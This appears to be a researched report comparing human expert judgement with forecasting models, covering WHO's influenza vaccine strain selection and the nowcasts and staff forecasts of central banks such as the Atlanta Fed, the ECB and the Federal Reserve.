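The record doesn't show that either experts or models choose influenza strains better. Over a decade of recommendations, PREDAC, a prediction method developed in China, has done about as well as WHO. A newer model, VaxSeer, did better than the official choices in a test on past seasons, but such tests tend to overstate models' performance. It is also harder to separate the experts' performance from the models' than it is at the National Hurricane Center, because WHO's experts see some models' forecasts, and the report explaining their February 2026 choice doesn't include those forecasts.

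### From throat swab to recommendation

Laboratories in WHO's surveillance network test 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week throughout the year, according to training slides from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They identify the type of influenza and send some of the viruses to specialised centres. CDC, which runs one of these centres, asks for shipments to arrive by the end of December for the experts' February meeting and by 1 August for their September meeting.

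The centres sequence the gene for the surface protein haemagglutinin and use it to place each virus on a family tree. A clade is a branch containing all the descendants of one ancestor, and its smaller branches are subclades. The experts compare trees from successive months and different regions to see which subclades are spreading.

A new subclade matters for the vaccine only if existing antibodies recognise it poorly. To test this, technicians infect a ferret that has never had influenza with a vaccine virus and collect its blood serum. Influenza viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies can prevent this. The technicians repeatedly halve the serum's strength and record its titre, the highest dilution that still prevents clumping (320 for a 320-fold dilution). Laboratories class recognition of a new virus as poor if the serum's titre against it is at most an eighth of its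 titre against the vaccine virus, for example 40 instead of 320. Some H3N2 viruses barely clump red blood cells, so laboratories also test whether the serum stops a virus from infecting cells.

Most people, unlike these ferrets, have had influenza before, so laboratories repeat the tests with serum from vaccinated people. For the February 2026 meeting, WHO had 15 sets of these samples, from children, adults and people over 65. Rebecca Kondor, who leads genomic analysis in CDC's influenza division and advises WHO, told a meeting of US vaccine advisers in October 2025 that her colleagues mostly choose samples from people who responded well to the vaccine, according to the FDA transcript. If these people's antibodies recognise a new virus poorly, the likely cause is a change in the virus rather than a weak response to the vaccine. Researchers also share early estimates of how well the current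 vaccine is working with the experts in confidence.

The experts then review which candidate vaccine viruses are available. Virologists have to pick promising viruses months before the meeting, grow them in eggs and cells, and test them. The experts cannot realistically choose a virus that nobody has prepared, as the US committee found with A/Fujian in 2003.

Nine advisers from WHO's collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories took part in the February 2026 decision. For each kind of influenza virus, they recommend one virus for egg-based vaccines and one for vaccines made in other ways. Kondor (2026), in *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization*, describes the aim as finding viruses that will produce immunity against the subclades likely to circulate together. The best choice may therefore be a virus that protects fairly well against several subclades, even if another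 would protect better against the most common one.

### How much weight forecasts get

Kondor's outline of the process lists eight items of shared data and analyses, including family trees, antibody maps, human serum and "fitness forecasting", which estimates how fast each group of viruses will spread. Researchers began publishing such forecasts for influenza in the 2010s. John Huddleston and Trevor Bedford, who supply forecasts to WHO's decision-makers, write in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (2025) that models "partially" inform the decision. WHO (2026) listed a collaborating centre for modelling among the participants in its September 2026 meeting.

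The forecasts don't seem to matter much in the choice of strains. In its February 2026 report, WHO justified each choice by describing which viruses were circulating and how well antibodies recognised them. It mentioned fitness forecasting only in the acknowledgements, where it thanked "modelling groups". None of the nine advisers represented the modelling centre. Forecasts may still have influenced the discussion, or helped virologists decide months earlier which candidate viruses to prepare.

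The judgement of WHO's advisers is hard to evaluate because outsiders don't have the forecasts that the advisers saw, and so can't tell when the advisers overrode a model or whether they were right to. A hurricane forecaster's judgement is easier to evaluate because anyone can compare the forecast with the guidance that the forecaster saw.

### Three ways to predict a strain

Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published an influential fitness model in 2014. It estimates from a virus's haemagglutinin sequence how fast the virus will spread. Changes at the sites that antibodies target count in the virus's favour, because they help it escape existing immunity. Mutations elsewhere count against it, because most of them are harmful. The model then multiplies each virus's current share by its estimated fitness and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For clade *i*, with current share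 *x* and fitness *F*,

future share of clade *i* = *x*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / (*x*₁*F*₁ + *x*₂*F*₂ + …)

Suppose three clades have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and fitness values of 0.5, 1 and 4. Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 35, 20 and 40, which add up to 95. The smallest clade is therefore predicted to become the largest, with 40/95, or 42%. But the forecast depends heavily on the current shares. If the third clade's current share is really 5%, and the other two are proportionally larger, its predicted share falls to 26%, and the first clade remains the largest.

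Huddleston and Bedford's model replaces part of the fitness estimate with a measure of how densely the family tree branches around a virus, because a virus with many recent close relatives has probably been spreading quickly.

*Evaluating the performance of the PREDAC method in flu vaccine recommendations* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recommends vaccine strains from recent data, without projecting shares into the future. A classifier uses 12 physical and chemical features of the haemagglutinin protein to predict whether the same antibodies would recognise two H3N2 viruses. PREDAC links viruses that pass this test into a network, which it divides into clusters. It recommends a virus from a new cluster if the cluster has grown for the past three months and makes up more than 15% of viruses in the current month. Otherwise, it keeps the previous vaccine strain.

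The threshold protects against changing the vaccine because of a brief local outbreak. It also prevents PREDAC from recommending a virus that is still rare, however fast it is growing. In the example above, the third clade would have to reach 15% before PREDAC could choose it, even if a fitness model had already predicted its success.

VaxSeer combines two predictions, how common each virus will be and how well a candidate vaccine will match it. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025), the paper that introduced VaxSeer, describes the result as an estimate of antigenic match that takes account of each virus's "relative dominance" in the coming season. In simplified form, a candidate's coverage score is a weighted average:

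coverage = sum over all viruses of (predicted share × predicted match)

Suppose a model predicts that three clades will have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Candidate A scores 0.9 out of 1 for its match to the first clade but only 0.2 for each of the other two. Weighting these scores by the clades' shares gives a coverage of 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.04, or 0.55. Candidate B scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, so its coverage is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.12, or 0.63. B is the better choice, even though A matches the most common clade better. Choosing strains by coverage is close to the aim that Kondor describes, so VaxSeer addresses more of the committee's task than the other two methods do. But the score doesn't account for whether manufacturers can grow the virus and deliver the vaccine on time.

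### Good results in hindsight

VaxSeer's developers tested it on ten years of past seasons. They report that it "consistently" selected strains with a better measured match to the circulating viruses than the officially recommended strains. Its predicted match also correlated strongly with how well the vaccine worked and how much illness it prevented.

These results are promising, particularly the correlation with illness, because preventing illness matters more than laboratory scores. But a test on past seasons, or backtest, favours the model. Its developers already know which viruses became dominant, so even if they train it only on earlier data, they can try several designs and keep the one that does best. Researchers are also less likely to publish a model that does worse than WHO.

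A committee has to recommend a strain that manufacturers can make, whereas a model in a backtest may be able to select a virus that nobody had prepared at the time. And if the comparison uses antigenic match, the model is judged on the measure it was designed to maximize, while the experts were also trying to protect the vaccine supply.

Backtests can also use data that no one had when the experts made their decision. Huddleston and Bedford point out that researchers usually select sequences by the date of sample collection, not by the date a laboratory submitted them to the public database. For H3N2 samples from 2019, the gap averaged 98 days, and laboratories had submitted only 11% of the sequences within four weeks. A backtest that ignores this gap gives the model sequences from January that the experts did not yet have in February.

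But that advantage may be small. When Huddleston and Bedford removed the delay from their 12-month forecasts, the average error for the larger clades stayed at about 20 percentage points. The more serious concerns are that the model was designed with hindsight and that it was free to choose impractical viruses.

### PREDAC against WHO

Since 2013, PREDAC's developers have used the model to recommend H3N2 strains before they could know which virus would become dominant. Peng and colleagues count 19 recommendations up to February 2023. Six of the recommended strains had the same antigenic properties as the virus that became dominant, and another six had similar ones. Counting both groups as successes, PREDAC succeeded 12 times out of 19, or 63%. By the same standard, WHO succeeded in 12 of 21 seasons, or 57%.

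The percentages are not directly comparable because WHO's total includes two recommendations from 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when PREDAC made none. On the 19 occasions when both made a choice, WHO must have succeeded between 10 and 12 times. PREDAC therefore either tied with WHO or led by one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The definition of success is also generous. Peng and colleagues count PREDAC's choice for the 2014–15 northern season as similar to the dominant virus, although that winter is known for a badly matched H3N2 vaccine. If only choices with the same antigenic properties as the dominant virus count, PREDAC succeeded six times out of 19. WHO's total of 12 combines "same" and "similar" choices, so it doesn't show how the experts would do by that stricter standard. The comparison also omits the baseline of keeping the previous season's strain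 each time, which would show whether WHO or PREDAC had any skill.

The developers scored their own method, using WHO's reports to determine which virus had dominated. One of the lead researchers, Dayan Wang, is also among WHO's nine advisers. This connects the two sides closely, but it doesn't mean the scoring was unfair.

PREDAC's record also depends partly on its developers' judgment. In September 2017 the method found no major cluster, and its developers chose a minor one that had reached just over 10% of viruses, apparently below the 15% threshold in their rule. In February 2023 they chose a cluster that had been shrinking for two months. They assumed that the dominant cluster, A/Darwin/6/2021, wouldn't last because it had already circulated for more than two years. Both choices failed, but the second departure from the rule probably made no difference, because the supposedly new cluster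 they chose turned out to be part of the dominant one.

These cases resemble the adjustments that Meehl warned about. The developers had a plausible reason to expect change, but the age of a dominant virus is a weak clue, unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example, which was decisive enough to justify overriding a formula. A formula could include the virus's age if past seasons showed that it helped.

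Six of PREDAC's seven failures occurred because the public data contained few or no sequences from the virus that later became dominant, or little record of its spread. Experts face the same problem. In September 2022, for instance, A/Darwin/6/2021 had been dominant for half a year, and the cluster that replaced it didn't begin circulating until the following February. Experts and models may therefore often fail in the same seasons, in which case combining them would help less than their separate records suggest.

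By Grove and Meehl's reasoning, PREDAC is preferable if it performs as well as WHO's methods and is cheaper. Its developers call it simpler and less time-consuming than those methods. But most of the cost of choosing a vaccine comes from collecting and sequencing viruses, testing antibodies and preparing candidates. PREDAC depends on much of that work, and its developers present it as a supplement to the traditional approach.

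### How far ahead anyone can see

The experts usually choose a vaccine strain about a year before the target season peaks. H3N2 viruses accumulate three or four changes in the haemagglutinin protein each year, so the dominant virus that season may differ from any circulating when the experts meet. Huddleston and Bedford measured how much this lead time and the delay in sharing sequences limit forecasts.

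They took H3N2 sequences from samples collected between 2005 and 2019 and gave each one a realistic, randomly drawn submission delay. Their model forecast the viruses' shares 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, using only the sequences that would have been public at the time. They repeated this with an average delay of one month, and again with no delay. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for clades that began with a share of at least 10%.

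| Lead time | Three-month delay | One-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| 9 months | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 6 months | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 months | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Halving the lead time from 12 months to six reduced the average error from 20 points to 15. Sharing sequences sooner made almost no difference at 12 months but helped more at shorter lead times. With the usual delay in sharing, individual 12-month forecasts were wrong by as much as 78 points in either direction, so a clade expected to take over could almost disappear.

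The delay also makes it harder to estimate each clade's current share. When sequences arrived three months late on average, estimates for the larger clades were wrong by as much as 29 percentage points. Cutting the average delay to one month halved the typical spread of these errors, from 6 points to 3.

Shortening the lead time to six months reduced the total error across all clades by 53% on average, but improved the forecast for only 19 of the 31 dates tested. Faster sequencing alone increased the total error by 11%. Huddleston and Bedford suspect the cause is their model's tendency to overestimate how much large clades will grow, which extra sequences from those clades can make worse. When they replaced the model's fitness estimates with the best possible ones, calculated in hindsight, faster sequencing did help, but only about a quarter as much as the shorter lead time.

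The exact figures apply to one model, and the experts have information it lacks, such as antibody tests. But the experts, like the model, have to work from sequences that arrive late and predict a year ahead. Starting vaccine production later would help both, and might improve the match between the vaccine and circulating strains more than replacing the experts with a model. Production in eggs takes six to eight months. Huddleston and Bedford think mRNA vaccines, which don't need eggs, could reduce the time between choosing the strains and the peak of the season to six months. Several mRNA influenza vaccines had completed large trials by early 2025.

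Forecasters could also aim for the start of the season instead of its peak, which would shorten the lead time to nine months without new technology. On these figures, that would improve the average forecast for large clades by only one point.

### Subclade K

The 2025–26 season shows how quickly a reasonable choice can go wrong. In February 2025, WHO chose H3N2 viruses from subclade J.2 for the northern winter. J.2 was already splitting into several branches. One of them, J.2.4, had appeared in the summer of 2024 but was still uncommon and found mostly in South Asia. In the summer of 2025, a descendant of J.2.4 appeared with seven further changes, which scientists later named subclade K.

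WHO's experts met in Sapporo, Japan, in September 2025 to choose the 2026 vaccine for the southern hemisphere. They had data up to the end of August. J.2.4, a subgroup of H3N2, was growing in nearly every region, and its newest group had "expanded rapidly" (Kondor, 2025, *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization*). Ferret antibodies to the current cell-grown vaccine virus still recognised about 93% of recent H3N2 viruses, but antibodies to the egg-grown version recognised less than 60%. Serum from vaccinated people was significantly weaker against many of the new viruses.

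No single virus would cover every branch. Antibodies to J.2.4 recognised most other branches poorly, and vice versa. Kondor told the US advisers that it had been "extremely difficult" to find one virus that worked against all of them. The experts chose J.2.4 viruses, A/Singapore for egg-based vaccines and A/Sydney for the rest. Kondor described J.2.4 as "likely to predominate", and tests showed that antibodies to the chosen viruses also recognised the newest group well.

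Kondor's slides support this choice with growth in observed shares and antibody results, but include no fitness-model forecasts. It is unclear whether model forecasts also supported choosing J.2.4, or whether any predicted that the newest group would eventually dominate.

It was too late for the northern winter, because manufacturers had already made the vaccine. The table shows how often ferret antibodies to each vaccine virus recognised recent H3N2 viruses poorly in the red blood cell test. The figures for February to August 2025 come from Kondor's talk to the US advisers, and the later ones come from her March 2026 slides.

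| Vaccine virus | Chosen | Poorly recognised, February–August 2025 | Poorly recognised, September 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/District of Columbia (cell-grown) | February 2025 | 7% | 73% |
| A/Croatia (egg-grown) | February 2025 | 41% | 86% |
| A/Sydney (cell-grown) | September 2025 | – | 21% |
| A/Singapore (egg-grown) | September 2025 | – | 47% |

The September choice performed much better than the February one, although the experts had made it before K became dominant. The totals are not quite comparable, because some laboratories tested different numbers of viruses against each serum. But the centres in Atlanta, London and Melbourne each tested as many viruses against A/Sydney as against A/District of Columbia, 1,936 in all. Antibodies to A/Sydney recognised 80% of these viruses well, compared with 10% for A/District of Columbia.

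This suggests that a forecaster in February 2025 only had to predict that J.2.4 would take over, not foresee its descendant, subclade K, which did not yet exist. PREDAC's rule would probably have missed the rise of J.2.4 because it was still uncommon. A fitness model could in principle have predicted it, but its developers would need to show a forecast dated before the meeting. Even then, the experts could have acted on the forecast only if a suitable J.2.4 candidate had been ready.

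The antibody test results are themselves uncertain. The Melbourne centre found that antibodies to the egg-grown A/Singapore virus recognised 81% of its H3N2 viruses well, while the Beijing centre found only 22%. The centres receive viruses from different places, so some of this gap may reflect real differences between the viruses. But at the London centre, the same antibodies recognised 44% of viruses well in the red blood cell test and only 13% of a smaller set in the cell infection test. Most influenza vaccine is still made in eggs, so this uncertainty affects most doses.

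A vaccine can protect people even when ferret antibodies recognise the circulating virus poorly. Laboratory results had led people to expect very little protection in the 2025–26 season. Interim US estimates published in March 2026 showed lower effectiveness than in recent seasons, but CIDRAP reported that the vaccines had protected people better than expected. Past infections and vaccinations can give people some protection that a ferret infected only once doesn't have. A model that predicts ferret results perfectly could therefore still be wrong about how many people will fall ill.

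### The choices made in 2026

In February 2026 WHO replaced the H3N2 component with subclade K viruses, A/Darwin/1454/2025 for egg-based vaccines and A/Darwin/1415/2025 for other vaccines. CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots* reports that a panel of FDA advisers unanimously endorsed the choice two weeks later. The decision needed little foresight because K was already dominant in most regions, and antibodies to the new vaccine viruses recognised it better than antibodies to the old ones did. PREDAC's rule would very probably have led to the same change.

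The influenza B component was a bolder choice. The previous September, the experts had seen that antibodies to the vaccine virus recognised C.3.1 poorly, but they kept the old strain because C.3.1 was still uncommon. They changed it in February, although few people had influenza B that winter and the C.3 and C.3.1 viruses had begun to increase only in the preceding weeks. Under a rule that required three months of growth, the change might have been delayed until another meeting. The experts will deserve credit for acting early if C.3.1 spreads widely this winter, but the change may have brought little benefit if older B viruses dominate.

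In September 2026 the experts kept all the February strains for the 2027 southern season, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. They had reviewed another seven months of data, from a period when both influenza A subtypes and influenza B circulated.

In *Mathematical AI Predicts 40% and 57% Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, Wang and Wei (2026) forecast how well the new northern vaccine will work. They measured how far the haemagglutinin sequences of viruses collected each August and September differed from the vaccine strains. They then related these distances to the vaccine's measured effectiveness in 13 past seasons and applied the result to 87 US viruses from August and September 2026. Both of their models predict an effectiveness of about 57% against H3N2 in the United States this winter. For H1N1 they predict 40% and 34%, and for influenza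 B 47% and 51%.

The agreement on H3N2 is weak support because both models use the same viruses and only 26 past results. But Wang and Wei released their numbers early in the season and named the official estimates they want readers to check them against. The CDC presented preliminary estimates for the last season in June, so a first comparison may be possible next summer.

Even an accurate forecast of effectiveness would not show that a model could have chosen a better strain. To show that, modellers would have to submit their choices before WHO's next meeting, in February 2027, and pick only from the candidate viruses available to the experts. Laboratories could then test antibodies to the viruses each group chose against those that circulate the following winter.

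## Does a central bank's judgement improve on its models?

Central banks produce forecasts at several stages, so evaluators can compare a model's forecast with the adjusted version that staff publish, and the staff's forecast with the one policymakers prefer. The evidence for judgement is stronger in the first comparison. At the European Central Bank (ECB), staff forecasts of economic growth have recently been more accurate than the bank's newest models. At the US Federal Reserve, an influential 2008 study found that policymakers added almost nothing to their staff's forecasts, though later research has been more favourable.

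### From a data release to a vote

The first official figure for a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) arrives about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, economists rely on a nowcast, an estimate they update as monthly statistics such as industrial production and retail sales come out.

The nowcast then goes into a staff forecast for the next few years. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Central Banking economic modelling for forecasting and policy analysis*, describes how the ECB produces this forecast. Staff start from their previous forecast, rerun the models with new assumptions about oil prices and the like, and add the latest data and any change in long-term trends. Then they adjust the result. They may decide that higher oil prices will feed through to other prices faster than the model implies, or that a weak month is a statistical quirk.

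Policymakers receive the staff forecast, discuss the risks and vote on the interest rate. At the Fed, the policymakers on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) also make their own forecasts and can consult the staff's. A fall in industrial production might therefore lower the nowcast, have much less effect on the staff forecast because staff treat it as temporary, and still affect the vote because policymakers fear a recession.

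### How a surprise moves a nowcast

Many nowcasts use a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a few hidden factors drive many economic series. With a single factor *f*, which roughly stands for the strength of the economy, the model for series *i* in month *t* is

*x*ᵢₜ = *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

*f*ₜ = *φf*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *x* is the series' departure from its average, and *λ* measures how strongly the series moves with the factor. The term *e* covers whatever affects only that series, such as a strike at one large factory. In the second equation, a strong month tends to follow another, apart from a new shock *u*.

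Nobody observes *f*, so economists estimate it with the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. The filter first carries last month's estimate forward and uses it to forecast each series. When a statistic comes out, the filter moves the estimate of *f* by a fraction of the difference between the published figure and that forecast. If *P* is the variance of the current estimate's error and *R* is the variance of *e*, the fraction is

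*K* = *λP* / (*λ*²*P* + *R*)

Suppose that the GDP nowcast is 2.0% and the model forecasts a 0.3% rise in industrial production, but production falls by 0.1%. The surprise is −0.4 points. With *λ* = 0.5, *P* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.3, *K* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the estimate of *f* falls by 0.2. If each unit of *f* is worth 1.2 points of GDP growth, the nowcast falls by 0.24 points, to 1.76%. Economists call the surprise "news", and the whole update reduces to

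revision = weight × (published figure − model's forecast of it)

The weight here is 0.6. If industrial production were a noisier series, with *R* at 0.9, the weight would be 0.24 and the nowcast would fall by about 0.1. A fall in production that the model had forecast correctly would not change the nowcast.

When several statistics come out together, the nowcast changes by the sum of their effects. On 28 March 2025 the New York Fed raised its nowcast for the first quarter from 2.72% to 2.86%, according to investingLive's *NY Fed GDP tracker paints a different picture* (2025). Consumer spending was weaker than the model's forecast, but manufacturers' new orders were stronger. An economist who distrusts one release can see how much it contributed and discount that amount.

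Some changes in a nowcast come from revisions to old data rather than from new data. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) follows the ECB's nowcast for the third quarter of 2025 through 12 fortnightly updates. Weak industrial production lowered the nowcast in mid-August and mid-October. The rise in mid-September came mainly from statisticians' revisions to earlier production figures.

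### GDPNow and the gold bars

GDPNow, which Patrick Higgins of the Atlanta Fed developed in 2011, forecasts 13 components of GDP and combines them much as the official statisticians do:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The Atlanta Fed (2025) describes GDPNow as a running estimate with "no subjective adjustments", and not as an official forecast. Readers can see which component has changed, but an error in one component directly affects the total.

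In late 2024 gold owners began to move bars into the United States before any tariffs could apply to them. Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, suggests that bars stored in London went to Switzerland, where refiners recast them in a size that the New York market accepts. US imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November to $28.7 billion in January. Trade statistics listed them as "finished metal shapes", among industrial supplies, and Higgins admits that he had trouble spotting them at first.

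GDPNow subtracted the gold bars as if they were ordinary imports for consumption, although moving gold between vaults does not change the economy's output. On 28 February 2025 its nowcast for first-quarter growth fell from an annual rate of 2.3% to −1.5%, which left it 4.4 points below the first nowcast on 31 January. Foreign trade, including gold, had lowered the estimate by 3.3 points over that period. Weaker consumer spending had also lowered it by 1.2 points, and small gains elsewhere slightly offset the fall.

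The trade report used that day did not separate gold from other imports, but the full report on 6 March showed that gold accounted for 60% of January's increase in the goods trade deficit. By then Higgins had written a second version of the model that left gold out of exports and imports. According to *GDPNow* (Pendered, 2025), the Atlanta Fed had changed the code mid-quarter only once before, during the pandemic in 2020. The Atlanta Fed published both versions until the end of April, then made the gold-adjusted one standard.

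| Date of nowcast (2025) | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 2.9% | – |
| 26 February | 2.3% | – |
| 28 February | −1.5% | – |
| 12 March | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 28 March | −2.8% | −0.5% |
| 1 April | −3.7% | −1.4% |
| 16 April | −2.2% | −0.1% |
| 24 April | −2.5% | −0.4% |
| 29 April (final) | −2.7% | −1.5% |

On 30 April the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first estimate of first-quarter GDP growth, −0.3%. It revised this to −0.2% and then −0.5%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GDP decreased 0.5% in Q1* (2025). BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) puts first-quarter growth at −0.6%. The gold-adjusted version was closer to all four figures.

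The gold imports are about as close as economics gets to Meehl's broken leg, because economists could verify them, the model had no term for them, and the direction of the error was obvious. An expert could have acted before 28 February, since Swiss export data usually come out a week or more before the first US trade report. Higgins chose not to rely on the Swiss data because they did not come from the US government. He decided instead to exclude trade in industrial supplies from the model until the full report appeared.

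The size of the correction was less obvious. If gold imports had stayed at their January–February average, they would have exceeded the previous quarter's level by $266 billion at an annual rate. That is about 0.9% of GDP, or 3.6 points of annualised quarterly growth. Adding 3.6 points to the final standard nowcast would have given 0.9%, which is 1.2 points too high, while the adjusted model's −1.5% was too low by the same amount.

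That adjusted nowcast also benefited from some luck. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) compares the final nowcasts with BEA's first estimate. The table shows how many percentage points each part of GDP contributed to growth.

| | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow | BEA's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports minus imports | −5.26 | −4.05 | −4.83 |
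| Change in inventories | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.25 |
| Everything else | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The adjustment made the trade component less accurate. Other imports also rose sharply, by more than either version predicted, and including gold in the standard version partly made up for that underestimate. The adjusted version came closer to total growth because it subtracted less for trade, which offset more of a large error on inventories. Removing the gold was still right, but the halved error in that one quarter overstates how much it helped.

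The mistake on inventories involved a judgement by BEA, which affected the official growth figure used to score the forecasts. Imported goods should turn up in shops, factories or warehouses, but the monthly inventory data did not show enough of them, so BEA raised its March inventory figures to allow for the imports. Higgins cites an estimate that this added 1.2 points to growth, equal to the gold-adjusted model's entire error.

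Professional forecasters beat all of these models that quarter. The blog MishTalk records a consensus forecast of 0.2%, half a point too high, and a final New York Fed nowcast of 2.63%, nearly three points too high. The New York nowcast was wrong in the other direction, possibly because a factor model does not subtract imports, and strong imports usually accompany a strong economy.

Professional forecasters have no such advantage over a longer period. Higgins compared GDPNow's forecasts from 2021 to early 2025 with those of the Blue Chip survey of forecasters. The survey's errors were slightly larger than GDPNow's 80 days before the GDP release and also larger 20 days before it. Before the pandemic, GDPNow had been moderately less accurate than the survey at the longer lead time and about as accurate within a month of the release.

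This record slightly overstates the model's accuracy. For early 2025, Higgins used the gold-adjusted nowcasts, which include a correction that a person made to the model, and some of these are for dates before that version existed. GDPNow's final nowcasts missed by 0.65 points on average over the 17 quarters. The average would be about 0.72 with the standard version's last nowcast in place of the adjusted one.

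The repair also did not prevent other large errors. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) give a final nowcast of 3.0% for the last quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate was 1.4%. For the following quarter, the final nowcast was 1.2% and the first official estimate was 2.0%.

### What staff add at the ECB

Central bank staff usually apply judgement by adjusting the forecast itself, rather than repairing the model as in the GDPNow episode. The ECB has recently published a useful test of such adjustments.

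The pandemic made the ECB's older GDP models much less accurate, so its staff built new ones. These use two equations to predict GDP growth from output in industry, services and construction. One equation uses sector forecasts from factor models, and the other uses forecasts from vector autoregressions, in which each series depends on the recent past of all the series. Staff combine the two probability distributions and report the median.

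Eraslan and colleagues scored the models on the 14 quarters from early 2022 to mid-2025, mostly using the data as they stood at the time. The new models were noticeably more accurate than the old ones, but the official staff projections, which include judgement, were more accurate overall than the new models.

This is better evidence for judgement than most central banks offer, because the models were designed with the post-pandemic period in mind, which gave them an advantage in the backtest. On data from before the pandemic, the new models were less accurate than the old ones.

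Fourteen quarters is a small sample, and the comparison cannot show which adjustments helped. The official projections also draw on other models, which may explain some of their advantage. A cleaner test would be to save the model-based projection just before judgement enters in Ciccarelli's sequence, then score both it and the final projection. The Bank of England's comparison with an unadjusted run of COMPASS is closer to this design, and it also showed that the model alone would have done no better.

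Other institutions also routinely use this kind of judgement. For example, according to the Economics Observatory, the UK Treasury adjusts its GDP nowcast from the top down when an extraordinary event may not show up in the regular data.

### Machine learning as a check on the staff

The ECB also uses a machine-learning model to judge whether its inflation forecast is too high or too low. The model, a quantile regression forest, consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups by a series of simple tests, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%. To make a forecast, the model finds the past periods in the same groups as the present and collects the inflation rates that went with them. If 100 equally relevant outcomes are ranked from lowest to highest, about two-thirds of them lie between the 16th and the 84th.

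*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) explains how ECB staff use this range. The forest uses 60 variables, including wages, costs and expectations, and has been part of the preparation for interest-rate decisions since the end of 2022. If the staff projection lies near or below the bottom of the range, the model signals a considerable risk that inflation will be higher than projected.

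In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the range lay above the staff projection for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Both times, core inflation turned out to be 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range.

This is promising, but it covers only four quarters, which the model's developers and users chose. It also counts slightly against the staff, who would have done better in those two quarters if they had moved their projection towards the model's. That could be a general fault or a coincidence. The ECB could find out which by recording each warning, whether staff changed the projection in response, and which figure was closer to the outcome.

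A forest of this kind cannot predict an inflation rate higher than any in its data, because its forecasts are averages or percentiles of past outcomes. It would therefore be a poor sole guide to a record surge, even if it detected rising pressure early.

Eraslan and colleagues tested a similar forest on GDP. It was less accurate than the main new models several months ahead but more accurate near the end of the quarter, with the clearest gains in 2022. In a longer test starting in 2017, it was slightly less accurate. They recommend using it as a cross-check, which seems right because its advantage may depend on unusual times.

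Other central banks are taking a similar approach. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports on a 2026 survey of 31 institutions. Most still use traditional models, but most economics departments now also use some machine learning or AI. Four-fifths of the larger banks reported using it.

None of the ECB tools described here is a language model. The Economics Observatory reproduces what it calls a subjective rating of forecasting methods by one economist, who considers language models strong at prediction but weak at explaining causes. The results of testing a language model on past data would be hard to trust, because the training data of a model trained in 2025 includes text about the inflation of 2022. Central banks would need to collect the model's forecasts before they knew the outcomes and compare them with staff forecasts made on the same day.

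### Policymakers against their staff

The best-known test of a committee's judgement compares policymakers with their own staff. Christina and David Romer (2008) collected forecasts by the FOMC and by the Fed's staff, whose forecasts appeared in an internal document called the Greenbook. They estimated an equation of the form

outcome = *a* + *b* × staff forecast + *c* × FOMC forecast + error

If policymakers add useful information, *c* should be positive. Suppose the staff predict 2.0% inflation, the FOMC predicts 2.4%, and *a* is zero. If *b* and *c* are both 0.5, the best prediction is 2.2%. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the best prediction is 2.0%, and anyone who has the staff forecast can ignore the committee's.

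The Romers found almost exactly the second pattern. Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, report the Romers' result for inflation and unemployment as essentially a weight of one on the staff forecast and zero on the FOMC's. The staff forecasts also had smaller mean squared errors. When the two forecasts differed, the difference helped predict what the committee did to interest rates, so policymakers "may indeed act on information that is of little or negative value". The Romers suggested that staff should present policy options with their likely results, and that policymakers should choose among them without debating the forecasts.

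That proposal resembles the case for following the model, but the evidence is different. The staff forecast already contains expert judgement, so the Romers showed that a second group of experts added little to the first. Their result does not show whether either group forecasts better than a model used without adjustment.

The two forecasts are also often so close that it is hard to tell which deserves more weight. The think tank Brookings compared staff forecasts with the median FOMC forecast for years up to 2017 and found an average gap of 0.21 percentage points for the next year's GDP growth. Suppose staff forecasts typically miss by 1 point and the two forecasts differ by about a quarter of a point. With 40 unrelated forecasts, the standard error of *c* would be about 0.6, too large to reliably tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 1.

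Later studies find more value in the committee's views. *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?* (Ellis and Liu, 2013) examines the FOMC's two groups separately. The presidents of the regional Reserve Banks improved on the staff's forecasts of growth and unemployment, while the governors in Washington improved on the staff's inflation forecasts. Treating the committee as one forecaster may hide both contributions.

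Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on staff forecasts in more recent years, and that they added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This fits the argument that experts help most when conditions differ from those in past data, though a few episodes probably influence the result heavily.

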